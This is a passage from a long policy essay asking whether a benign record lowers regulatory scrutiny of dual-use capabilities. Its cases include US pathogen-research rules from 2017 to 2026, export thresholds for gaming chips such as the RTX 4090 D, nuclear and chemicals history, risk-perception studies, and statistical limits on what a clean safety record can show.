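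The board argued that reviewers should focus on whether an activity could produce a dangerous pathogen, "not on the specific experimental approach or method" (NSABB 2023, slides). This argument was about capability and did not depend on any accident in vaccine research. The board also recommended an urgent federal review for work critical to public health or national security. Ending the exclusions would therefore have required researchers to justify the riskiest projects, but it would not have banned vaccine research. A useful vaccine would still have counted in a project's favour.

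Biosecurity specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) welcomed the change and wanted reviewers to focus on the pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect to produce. One public comment to the board went further and called for legally binding regulation without exceptions.

Critics, many of them virologists, feared that the board's proposals would hold up ordinary research. *White House seeks input on tightening rules for risky pathogen research* (2023), a news story reposted by Awesome Capital, reported concern for routine studies important to public health. By September 2023 the White House was looking for ways to reduce how many projects would need the stricter review.

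The critics' concern was reasonable because the board had also proposed extending the review to less dangerous pathogens, including ones similar to the coronavirus. Either change alone might have added few projects, but together they could have brought in vaccine work on many common diseases. A three-month review is a serious delay if the disease is already spreading. This supports quick reviews and a narrower list of pathogens, but it doesn't show that a vaccine laboratory's modified virus is safer than anyone else's.

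### From the 2024 policy to the funding ban of 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a single policy for dual-use biological research and enhanced pathogens. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order that also put DNA screening rules in doubt. In it, he told officials to replace the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning research that makes a pathogen more harmful by giving it new properties.

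The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must first check that it does not fall under the ban.

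| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Any biological agent, if the research could cause serious harm to society |
| Vaccine development and surveillance | Excluded | Not excluded |
| The most dangerous projects | Could receive money after a review | Cannot receive federal money |
| Who reviews risky proposals | Specialists convened by HHS | One independent body for all funding agencies |

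The seven outcomes come almost word for word from the 2017 framework, under which reviewers were to take extra care with them. But the 2017 list covered work that disrupted immunity "without clinical or agricultural justification". The 2026 list omits those words, so a medical reason no longer exempts a project.

Purpose still matters in other ways. A project that aims for one of the outcomes can fall under the ban even if the experiment would probably fail, because the ban covers research that "seeks" one of them. A footnote allows reviewers to weigh the possible benefits of a new vaccine or treatment against the harm to society. The policy also states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. A vaccine project therefore has no automatic exemption, but its purpose may help it get approval.

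How much it will help is unclear, because the policy does not specify how large a medical benefit must be to outweigh a given risk. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight and thinks the policy could turn out either too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that other specialists worry that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

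The projects on hold give some support to these complaints. Officials suspended 40 after the 2025 order, and about half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension will last until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, and the later deadline falls in January 2027.

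The independent body should normally finish a review within 90 days. The review can take 30 days or less if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, much as the advisory board had recommended. But a laboratory preparing for a disease that has not yet caused an emergency may have to wait the full 90 days.

The policy also exempts purely computational research from its ban, including developing AI models and designing new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. If scientists propose to make what the computer designed, the rules apply to that proposal. The exemption makes some sense because a design cannot infect anyone, but it leaves the most worrying biological AI models outside the ban, and a design published online can end up in a laboratory that receives no American money. The government strongly encourages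 but does not require institutions without federal funding to follow the policy, and says a wider ban would need new legislation.

Removing the automatic exemption for vaccine work was the right decision, because a modified pathogen can be equally dangerous whatever its makers intended. The funding ban is harder to assess, because vague wording can discourage useful research well beyond the projects officials mean to stop, and the people who might have benefited will never know. Agencies could reduce the problem by publishing examples of vaccine projects that would and would not pass the review.

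### A marketing test for computer chips

Graphics processors reached a mass market through video games. Nvidia, the leading maker, dates its first one to 1999 and describes it as a product for three-dimensional graphics. Graphics processors can do many calculations at once, which later made them suitable for training AI models. By 2020 Nvidia was selling a version, the A100, for AI and scientific computing.

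In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, to slow the development of AI for weapons and surveillance. The rule considered both a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that these chips could be nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, and rewrote the rule in 2023.

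The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed. Officials now look at three things:

- the "total processing performance", a score for the chip's speed;
- the "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres;
- whether the company designed or marketed the chip for data centres, the large computing facilities where companies train AI models.

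The table shows what an exporter had to do under the 2023 rule to send a chip to China.

| Chip's score and density | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 4,800 or more | Get a licence, which officials will probably refuse | Notify the bureau and wait 25 days |
| Score of 1,600 to just under 4,800, with a density of 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which officials will probably refuse | Nothing under this rule |
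| Score of 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density of 1.6 to just under 5.92, or score of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify the bureau and wait 25 days | Nothing under this rule |
| Anything lower | Nothing under this rule | Nothing under this rule |

Marketing therefore matters at every controlled speed, but it can fully exempt a chip from control only below 4,800. Above that, a gaming chip qualifies for an easier procedure, in which the exporter notifies the bureau before the first shipment of an order. Officials can still object, and the exporter may not use this procedure to supply a military buyer.

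Officials and lawyers decide whether a chip is for data centres by looking at its features and the company's public materials. A socket for very fast connections to other chips and a press release recommending the chip for data centres both count as evidence. The mass-market test in the encryption rules also considers how a company sells its product, but it sets no upper limit on encryption strength.

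The bureau wanted to keep later consumer chips from falling under the controls as they became faster. According to CSET, officials wanted to lower the threshold to catch weaker data-centre chips, because a company could buy more of them and still train a large AI model. But a score of 1,600 alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products that they did not want to control. The bureau argued that some fast chips would be difficult to use in data centres to train large AI models, and it gave no weight to years of harmless gaming. The size of the gaming market did give it a practical reason to be careful, since a lower threshold for all chips would have affected many more customers.

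### The sum for the RTX 4090

To calculate a chip's score, the exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The exporter repeats this for each number format the chip supports and uses the highest result.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can do 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Full Specs*. Its score is therefore

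660.6 × 8 = 5,284.8,

or about 10 percent above the limit. It can do half as many 16-bit operations, but 330.3 × 16 gives the same score. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a company from lowering its score by quoting the speed for longer numbers.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* also lists a speed of 1,321.2 trillion operations per second. That figure includes the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some calculations. The export score excludes this shortcut, which would double the result.

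Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, on 28 December 2023, about ten weeks after the bureau announced the new rule. It has 456 of the units that do most of the AI calculations, instead of 512, and the same listed clock speed, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Ada Lovelace Architecture GPUs List*. If its AI speed falls in proportion, the score is

660.6 × 456/512 × 8 ≈ 4,707,

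just under the limit. A gaming chip with that score needs no licence under the rule. If Nvidia had marketed the same chip for data centres, the result would have been different. The chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 7.7, well above the 5.92 at which a data-centre chip with this score needs a full licence. The processor would be no better at training AI models, but the company's description of it would have changed its legal status.

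### Designing just below the limit

The RTX 4090 D lost about 11 percent of its AI speed but was only about 5 percent slower in games, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance*. Reviewers also raised its clock speed by 200 MHz. On paper, that would raise its score to about 5,080, back above the limit, although the card's power cap may keep it from sustaining that speed. To learn what a determined user can do, an evaluator would need to test the card after such changes as well as at its listed speed.

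Nvidia did the same with its next generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* gives an AI speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 trillion for the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D. These are 4-bit figures that include sparsity, so halving them to remove sparsity and multiplying by four for the bit length gives scores of about 6,704 and 4,750. The general-purpose and ray-tracing speeds that matter for games are the same in both.

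The rule partly succeeded. Because it measured AI performance, Nvidia had a reason to reduce that and leave the graphics alone. Chinese gamers kept most of what they wanted, and the chips became somewhat less useful for AI. A complete ban on fast graphics cards would have given Nvidia no reason to separate AI performance from graphics performance.

But the remaining difference is small. Going by the scores alone, a buyer would need about 1,123 RTX 4090 Ds to match 1,000 RTX 4090s. The difficulty of connecting so many gaming cards may protect national security more than the need to buy 12 percent more of them. The bureau's method adds the scores of chips on the same circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by putting several weaker chips on one board. It does not add the scores of separate cards that a customer buys and connects later.

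The score also leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Many AI tasks depend heavily on this rate. In August 2025 Nvidia released another Chinese version of the RTX 5090 D with a quarter less bandwidth but the same AI speed. It has the same score even though it is less capable for some AI work.

A more basic weakness of the marketing test is that a company's description does not bind its customers. A buyer can put a gaming card in a data centre even if the maker never suggested it. The test works better when it relies on physical features that make data-centre use difficult than when it relies on the company's press releases.

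### The limit in 2026

The marketing test and the 4,800 limit stayed in place through the main later changes to the chip rules. In 2025 officials began to ask for more evidence in some cases. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a company that makes or packages certain advanced chips for others must presume that the chips are for data centres and subject to the strictest controls. It can overcome this presumption with, for example, a statement from an approved chip designer.

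In January 2026 the government made it easier to export some much faster data-centre chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, instead of presuming they should refuse them, for chips with a score below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must show that the sale would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The rule changed how officials judge licence applications but did not amend the list that contains the marketing test.

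Officials may therefore approve a data-centre chip that scores more than four times the level at which a gaming chip loses its exemption. They justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and did not argue that the faster chips were harmless. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reported in April that most other applications to send controlled chips to China still face a presumption of denial.

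### Removing an exemption or capping it

A cap suits chips better than it would suit pathogens. An exporter can calculate a chip's score from its specifications in a few minutes, and anyone else would get the same answer. Nobody can score a pathogen as reliably before it exists. Reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce, and two competent panels could disagree about whether it meets the 2026 policy's test, which is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood".

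Mistakes also matter less under the chip rule. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so one gaming card that slips past the rule contributes almost nothing, and officials can tolerate some errors and adjust the limit later. An escaped pathogen could start an epidemic, so it makes sense to examine a risky vaccine project even if most such projects turn out to be safe.

A precise limit encourages companies to design products just below it, as Nvidia did twice, while a vague one may lead scientists to abandon work that officials would have allowed. The cap at least lets harmless users know in advance whether the rule covers them, which helps a company planning a new product and would help a vaccine laboratory just as much.

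The pathogen policy could provide some of that certainty without bringing back the old exclusion. Agencies could publish a list of routine vaccine procedures that experts do not expect to make a pathogen more dangerous, and let laboratories perform them without the independent review. A project that went beyond the list would need a review, however good its purpose.

Officials also need to review a numerical limit regularly. In the 1990s the United States used an earlier performance score to control exports of fast computers and chips. James Lewis recalls in a piece for CEPA that buyers got around the limit by combining weaker chips, and that officials had to keep raising it as ordinary products improved. The 4,800 limit faces the same pressure. If officials leave it alone, it will cover more and more gaming chips. If they raise it merely because consumer products have become faster, they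 will stop controlling chips that once worried them and are still just as useful for training AI.

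## Does a benign history lower scrutiny? The cases compared

A benign history has lowered scrutiny in some of these cases, though less often and less directly than the claim suggests. The table briefly answers the five questions for each case.

| Case | Which use came first? | What did the rules turn on? | What changed scrutiny? | What harm followed? | Was lower scrutiny justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
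| Encryption exports | Military | Key length, then mainly how companies sold the product | Civilian demand and easy copying lowered it | Criminals hid evidence; nobody can count how much | Yes |
| Hobby drones | Civilian, for small drones | Purpose, then also weight | Hobbyists' campaign lowered it; unsafe flights raised it | Flights near aircraft; armed groups abroad converted similar drones | For clubs, yes; barring future rules, no |
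| Gene synthesis | Civilian | Sequence, customer and, in the US, the buyer's funding | The pandemic and fear of AI-aided weapons raised it | No known attack | In 2010, yes; by 2024, hardly |
| AI models for biology | Civilian | Few rules, some based on training compute | Little has changed for specialised models | None known | For most models, but not the riskiest few |
| EU AI Act | Civilian | Purpose for systems, capability for models | Early warnings and then ChatGPT raised it | People made sexual images of others without consent | Only in part |
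| AI coding agents | Civilian | The user's nationality, in the June 2026 order | A new model's abilities and a bypass raised it | Extortion and spying with older models | Leaving older models on sale, yes |
| Vaccine work on pathogens | Medical | Purpose in 2017, likely results in 2026 | Expert advice and a new government raised it | None known | No |
| Gaming chips | Civilian | Speed, plus marketing below a cap | Concern about Chinese AI raised it | Unknown | Largely, because of the cap |

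Drones fit the claim best. The hobbyists' safety record helped them win a law that also protected ready-to-fly drones, which had contributed almost nothing to that record.

Encryption, gene synthesis and AI models for biology partly support the idea that a benign history lowers scrutiny. President Clinton cited civilian use when he moved encryption off the Munitions List, but not as evidence of safety. The lack of a known attack probably helped to keep DNA screening voluntary, yet officials later became stricter even though there was still no known attack. Some drug-discovery scientists admitted that years of beneficial work had left them naive about misuse. Across AI models for biology, however, the kind of organisation that builds a model is a better predictor of testing than the model's purpose.

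The remaining cases do not fit well with the idea that a benign history lowers scrutiny. The EU added its capability rules as general-purpose AI was becoming popular. The US government blocked a new model with no known victims but left older ones on sale even though they had been misused. Practical concerns alone could explain the exceptions for vaccine work and gaming chips.

Officials rarely argued that a capability was safe because people had used it without harm, although the Federal Aviation Administration came close for hobby aircraft. They more often said that customers needed the product or that foreign companies already sold it. These written reasons are an incomplete guide, though. Complacency is hard to document because officials who have stopped thinking about a danger don't record that they have.

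The cases also can't show how common the effect is, because most are American and all concern capabilities whose dangers eventually attracted attention. They leave out products that stayed harmless under light rules and any whose misuse nobody has noticed.

### Civilian origins and weaker governance

A broader comparison, of nuclear, biological and information technology, seems at first to support the claim. In the last chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2016), Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest of the three to govern and information technology as the hardest. Nuclear technology began as a government weapons project. The other two were mainly civilian, and people recognised their destructive potential only after their legitimate uses were well established.

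But Harris names several other causes. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only 15 countries had plants that could produce them. Biological weapons could use any of more than 125 controlled pathogens and toxins. A cyber weapon needs no special material, and about 15 billion devices were already connected to the internet. Governments also respond most strongly to threats to human life, and she suggests that cyberattacks had not led to concerted controls partly because they had killed nobody. Commercial interests mattered too, since American biotechnology and drug companies opposed on-site inspections under the treaty against biological weapons.

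These causes overlap so much that a comparison of three technologies cannot isolate the effect of origins. The classification is also debatable. Harris counts information technology as civilian in origin, though she acknowledges that the first modern computers broke codes and did calculations for the atomic bomb.

Her own list of controls makes the link with origins look even weaker. It covers 27 kinds of measure, such as treaties, export controls and codes of conduct, and shows which exist for each technology. Biological technology has 25, nuclear technology has 21 and part of another, and information technology has 5. The counts are a poor measure of how strong the controls are, because a Danish law on research counts as much as a worldwide treaty, and biology lacks the international inspections that nuclear technology has. But a civilian past clearly did not stop governments from regulating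 biology. It also cannot explain why they regulated information technology so much less, since by her account both have civilian origins. The threat to life explains that difference better.

In the preface to the same volume, the physicist Robert Rosner describes how capabilities escape control as they become ordinary. High-precision machine tools, for example, were once rare enough to control, but by 2016 a well-funded terrorist group could have afforded a workshop full of them. Falling prices are enough to cause this, even if nobody feels reassured about the tools.

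### An explanation that does not need reassurance

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a competing explanation in their 2023 study of 24 military technologies. They ask why rival states agree to limit some weapons but not others, and focus on two properties of the technology.

The first property, "distinguishability", is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, while many military drones look like civilian ones. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. The second property, "integration", is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can reveal secrets about many other weapons and industries, so states are less willing to allow inspections.

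Because some technologies changed over time, the study has 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, with few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, in which states often agreed but limited or avoided inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, in which agreement usually needed narrow terms or close inspection | 5 episodes, with almost no agreements |

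The five episodes in the last group are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, and Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed because states cannot properly verify compliance.

This account predicts much the same pattern as a benign history would. A product that people use harmlessly for years usually spreads through the economy, and armies may then adapt the civilian version. Technologies with long civilian histories therefore tend to have many uses, and their civilian and military versions tend to be hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe also note that commercial competition makes technologies cheaper, which encourages wide adoption. A civilian history may therefore help make a technology hard to control, even if it doesn't affect how dangerous officials think the technology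 is.

The accounts differ in what officials believe. If familiarity lowers scrutiny, we should expect officials to underestimate the danger. In Vaynman and Volpe's account, officials can be thoroughly alarmed and still fail to agree on controls.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space launchers. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Missiles had become easier to control even though civilian space launches had built up a longer record. Other things had changed too, including the balance of nuclear forces and the quality of spy satellites, but the growing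 civilian record cannot explain the agreement.

Growing familiarity with space technology, by contrast, did not make the Americans or the Soviets relax. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections of satellites, because American officials were confident they could recognise an orbiting bomb. In the following decade satellites took on many more civilian and military jobs, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and the Soviets wanted the civilian Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

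However, the study explains agreements between rivals, and most of the rules in the first table are national. An American official who inspects an American DNA supplier is not exposing military secrets to an enemy, so integration is a much smaller obstacle, though it can still make control expensive for ordinary users. How hard it is to tell uses apart also depends on what an inspector needs to know. DNA screening software, for example, can identify a toxin gene even if the customer's reason for ordering it is unknown. Vaynman and Volpe's account is therefore most convincing for export controls and treaties, and less so for drone registration or the testing of AI models.

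### Nuclear technology and India's test of 1974

Both accounts predict strong controls on nuclear technology. Harris expects them because the technology began with the bomb and governments dominated it. Vaynman and Volpe expect them because it has few uses and inspectors learn little about other weapons from a power station. But the United States also promoted civilian nuclear technology from 1953 through its Atoms for Peace programme, so the case may also show whether peaceful use made officials less careful.

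On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear device and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, a year before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, and the reactor was not under international inspection. The suppliers had relied on a promise of peaceful use, but the plutonium could still be used in an explosive.

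The failure is harder to blame on complacency. Vaynman and Volpe cite reports showing that American intelligence recognised the danger well before the test. In 1957 the Central Intelligence Agency warned that a country with sizeable civilian reactors and processing plants would need little more investment to start a weapons programme. According to a 1963 estimate, the early stages of making a plutonium bomb were almost indistinguishable from a peaceful programme. American officials, at least, knew the risk but still encouraged the spread of reactors, because they wanted the benefits and some influence over the countries that received them.

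After the test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) judges that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced much of the system that now restrains it. President Kennedy had predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens could have built or acquired them by now, but only ten did. Inspections of civilian reactors continue despite decades of peaceful power generation, so a long civilian record need not reduce scrutiny when everyone agrees how bad the worst outcome would be.

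Vermeer also describes a civilian technology that attracted scrutiny before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a pause in certain experiments, and laboratories around the world observed it. In 1975, about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions.

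The Asilomar scientists had an advantage over most regulators in these cases because few people yet depended on the technique. Vermeer uses the early internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. Once the effects are clear, so many people rely on the technology that it is hard to change.

### Chemicals that were already on sale

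American chemicals law shows more clearly what happens when legislators favour products already in use. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review industrial chemicals but, according to EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, grandfathered those in commerce between 1975 and 1977 without considering whether they were hazardous.

To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to find that it "will present" an unreasonable risk, which required conclusive data on that substance. To restrict a new chemical, the agency only had to find that it "may present" such a risk, and could rely on data about substances with a similar structure. The agency could therefore restrict a new chemical while leaving a nearly identical and equally toxic existing one unrestricted.

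About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the Environmental Protection Agency began its reviews in 1979. Stephenson (2006), in Senate testimony for the Government Accountability Office titled *Chemical Regulation*, reported that the EPA had since required testing of fewer than 200 of them, or less than one in 300. It had banned or limited only five of these chemicals or groups of chemicals, although companies had to give notice of significant new uses for 173 others. Over the same period, its reviews led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals. Even the reviews of new chemicals were not especially thorough, since companies did not have to test the chemicals before applying.

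This is close to the ideal comparison, because the same agency applied the same law to similar substances and the main difference was when they went on sale. Banning an existing chemical is more disruptive, because factories already use it. But that cannot fully explain why the agency needed stronger evidence of risk for existing chemicals, or why it had so much trouble getting test data on them.

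However, any chemical in commerce qualified under the law, even if it had no clean record and no one knew whether it was safe. The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems already on the market in much the same way.

Grandfathering can also make a history look benign. EPA warned that people might mistake the lack of controls on older chemicals for a sign that those chemicals were safer. If nobody has to test a chemical, its harms are also less likely to be discovered. Regulators should therefore check whether a clean record is partly the result of light rules.

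Congress amended the law in 2016 and set deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals, but the work is still slow. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 38 chemicals at some stage of evaluation or regulation and says EPA remains behind schedule. For one of them, the solvent 1-bromopropane, EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* dates the start of the evaluation to December 2016, the final evaluation to August 2020 and a proposed rule to July 2024. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reported in June that EPA had still not issued the required final rule. EPA is also under a court order to finish ten other evaluations by 31 December 2026.

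### Familiarity and perceived risk

Psychologists have found that people tend to see familiar hazards as less risky. In the classic studies, ordinary people rated many hazards for qualities such as how dreaded, familiar and controllable they seemed. *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?* explains that two dimensions, dread and the unknown, account for most of the differences in ratings between hazards. The method averages people's ratings, so it shows which hazards people fear but not how one person's fear changes with experience.

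Surveys that compare people find a similar pattern. Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, interviewed 1,355 members of the Australian public by telephone. People who were more familiar with nanotechnology were less likely to see a risk in it, even after adjusting for age and gender.

But "familiar" meant having heard of nanotechnology, talked about it or looked it up, rather than having lived safely with it for years. People who already liked technology may also have been more inclined to read about nanotechnology.

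The survey is unusual in including officials. Four of the 19 officials (about 21 percent) thought manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to health, compared with 66 percent of the public. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error gives a range of about 2 to 40 percent. Officials may also have been less worried because they knew more. When asked about cosmetics and sunscreens, 8 of the 18 who answered saw a risk, so their general confidence did not extend to every product.

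Familiarity may also make people more willing to accept a risk they still recognise. *Social Influence, Risk and Benefit Perceptions* compared attitudes to nuclear power and shale gas, which was less familiar. People who saw more risk were less willing to accept either technology, but the link was weaker for nuclear power (−0.30, where 0 means no link) than for shale gas (−0.39). The difference was statistically significant but modest, and the two technologies differ in many ways besides familiarity.

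*Longer is better* (2010) reports experiments that varied only how long something had supposedly existed. Participants rated acupuncture more favourably when they read that it was older, and they preferred an existing university requirement more strongly when they heard it had been in place longer. This is good evidence that age alone can improve people's opinion of a practice. However, the experiments measured approval, and participants did not have to judge a danger or decide how much testing to require.

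Research on near misses comes closer to what regulators do. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw such events as disasters that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers make the same mistake because they count near misses as successes. The mistake matters here because, in a record that lists only disasters, a drone flight that just missed an aircraft counts as another safe flight.

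Even trained and experienced people can underestimate familiar risks. *Korean Consumers' Recognition of Risks*, a study of chemical products, cites earlier work in which disaster rescue staff saw less risk in the kinds of disaster they knew better. *Pilot Study on Risk Perception in Practices with Medical Cyclotrons* concluded that familiar routines could make radiation workers underestimate risks, though its published figures imply only about 46 responses.

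Organisations can counter the tendency to relax scrutiny after a benign history. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems recorded on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. This evidence comes from a real organisation, but the researchers did not control what the leaders emphasised, and other things may have changed at the same time.

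Some of this probably applies to regulators, but how much is unknown, because officials also have rules to follow, colleagues who check their work and companies lobbying them. They are also judging a different kind of danger. Most of these studies concern accidents or side effects, which people can learn something about from personal experience. People learn very little about what a criminal could do with a coding agent by using it safely every day, so familiarity would be more misleading there, though none of the studies tested this.

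### How much history itself explains

A benign history can lower scrutiny, but in these cases it usually did so indirectly. Civilian use gave people a reason to resist controls, encouraged foreign suppliers and made inspections or bans more expensive. Sometimes legislators then wrote the leniency into law, as they did for drones. There is much less evidence that a benign history led officials to believe a capability was safe. The best first-hand evidence of that effect comes from the drug-discovery scientists, who were not regulators.

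In several cases, how widely a capability was used mattered more than whether that use was harmless. Encryption had hidden criminals' messages, older coding agents had helped extortionists, and the 1976 law favored old chemicals regardless of their toxicity. All three faced less scrutiny because they were already widely used or on sale, although none of these groups had a clean record. It would be more accurate to say that deployment lowers scrutiny and that a benign record sometimes adds to the effect.

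To measure what a benign history adds, researchers would need two capabilities matched for danger, cost of control and available substitutes, one with a long harmless record and one without. Officials could look for such a pair among AI models by giving those already on sale the same cyber tests as new ones, and then compare the restrictions they imposed on each. Outsiders cannot make that comparison while the government's cyber benchmarks are secret.

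An experiment would be easier. Researchers could give export officials or AI evaluators files on a capability that differ only in its history, with the same test results, number of lawful users and foreign substitutes. Half the files would describe the capability as new, and half would say that people had used it for six years without known harm. If officials asked for less testing in the second group, the record would be the cause. Some files in that group could add that nobody had looked for misuse during those six years. A careful official should give such a record little weight, and one who still asked for just as little testing would be responding to familiarity rather than evidence.

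## What a clean record can and cannot show

Ten million uses without a known incident can be close to proof of safety or almost worthless as evidence, depending mainly on who the users were and whether anyone would have noticed an incident.

### The rule of three

Doctors face a simple version of this problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet killed a patient. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. If a surgeon has performed a new operation 300 times without a death, the limit on the risk to the next patient is therefore about 1 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues thought surgeons needed the reminder because keyhole surgery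 was booming and some surgeons were claiming to have had no deaths or even complications.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose every use has the same probability *p* of causing an incident, and one use does not affect another. The chance of getting through *n* uses without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

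(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

For a coding agent with ten million clean sessions, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 10 million. The record is therefore consistent with as many as 300 incidents in the next billion sessions. That would be an excellent result if each incident were a lost file, but not if each were an attack on a hospital.

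The figure is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it can mislead when used to compare or combine risks, because it is deliberately pessimistic. A model with only 10,000 clean sessions has a limit of 300,000 incidents per billion sessions, a thousand times higher than the agent's. We know much less about that model, which is a good reason to test it more, but it may be no more dangerous than the agent.

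The rule also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. This is often reasonable for surgery, since every operation puts the patient at some risk, but much less so for deliberate misuse. Nearly all of the ten million sessions come from people who don't want to hurt anyone, so the sessions are very weak evidence of what would happen if somebody tried. An estimate of how often misuse would succeed should count only serious attempts in *n*. If there were 100 of these and none succeeded, up to about 3 percent of future attempts might still succeed, however many million ordinary sessions there were. The thousand hours that outside testers spent trying to break Fable 5's safeguards may therefore be better evidence about them than a much longer period of ordinary use.

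Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that similar limits are much harder to set for AI, which has little historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways. A chatbot's clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's, because every flight tests the wings but most conversations do not test the chatbot's safeguards.

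### How much a clean record should change an estimate

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would sometimes help an attacker cause serious harm. For simplicity, assume a safe model never would. The regulator then learns that the model has a clean record and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update that estimate.

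The calculation depends on λ, the number of known incidents that a dangerous model would have been expected to cause by now. If incidents occur independently, the chance that a dangerous model has caused none is e^(−λ). A safe model is certain to have a clean record. Starting from 50 percent, the probability that the model is dangerous becomes

e^(−λ) / (1 + e^(−λ)).

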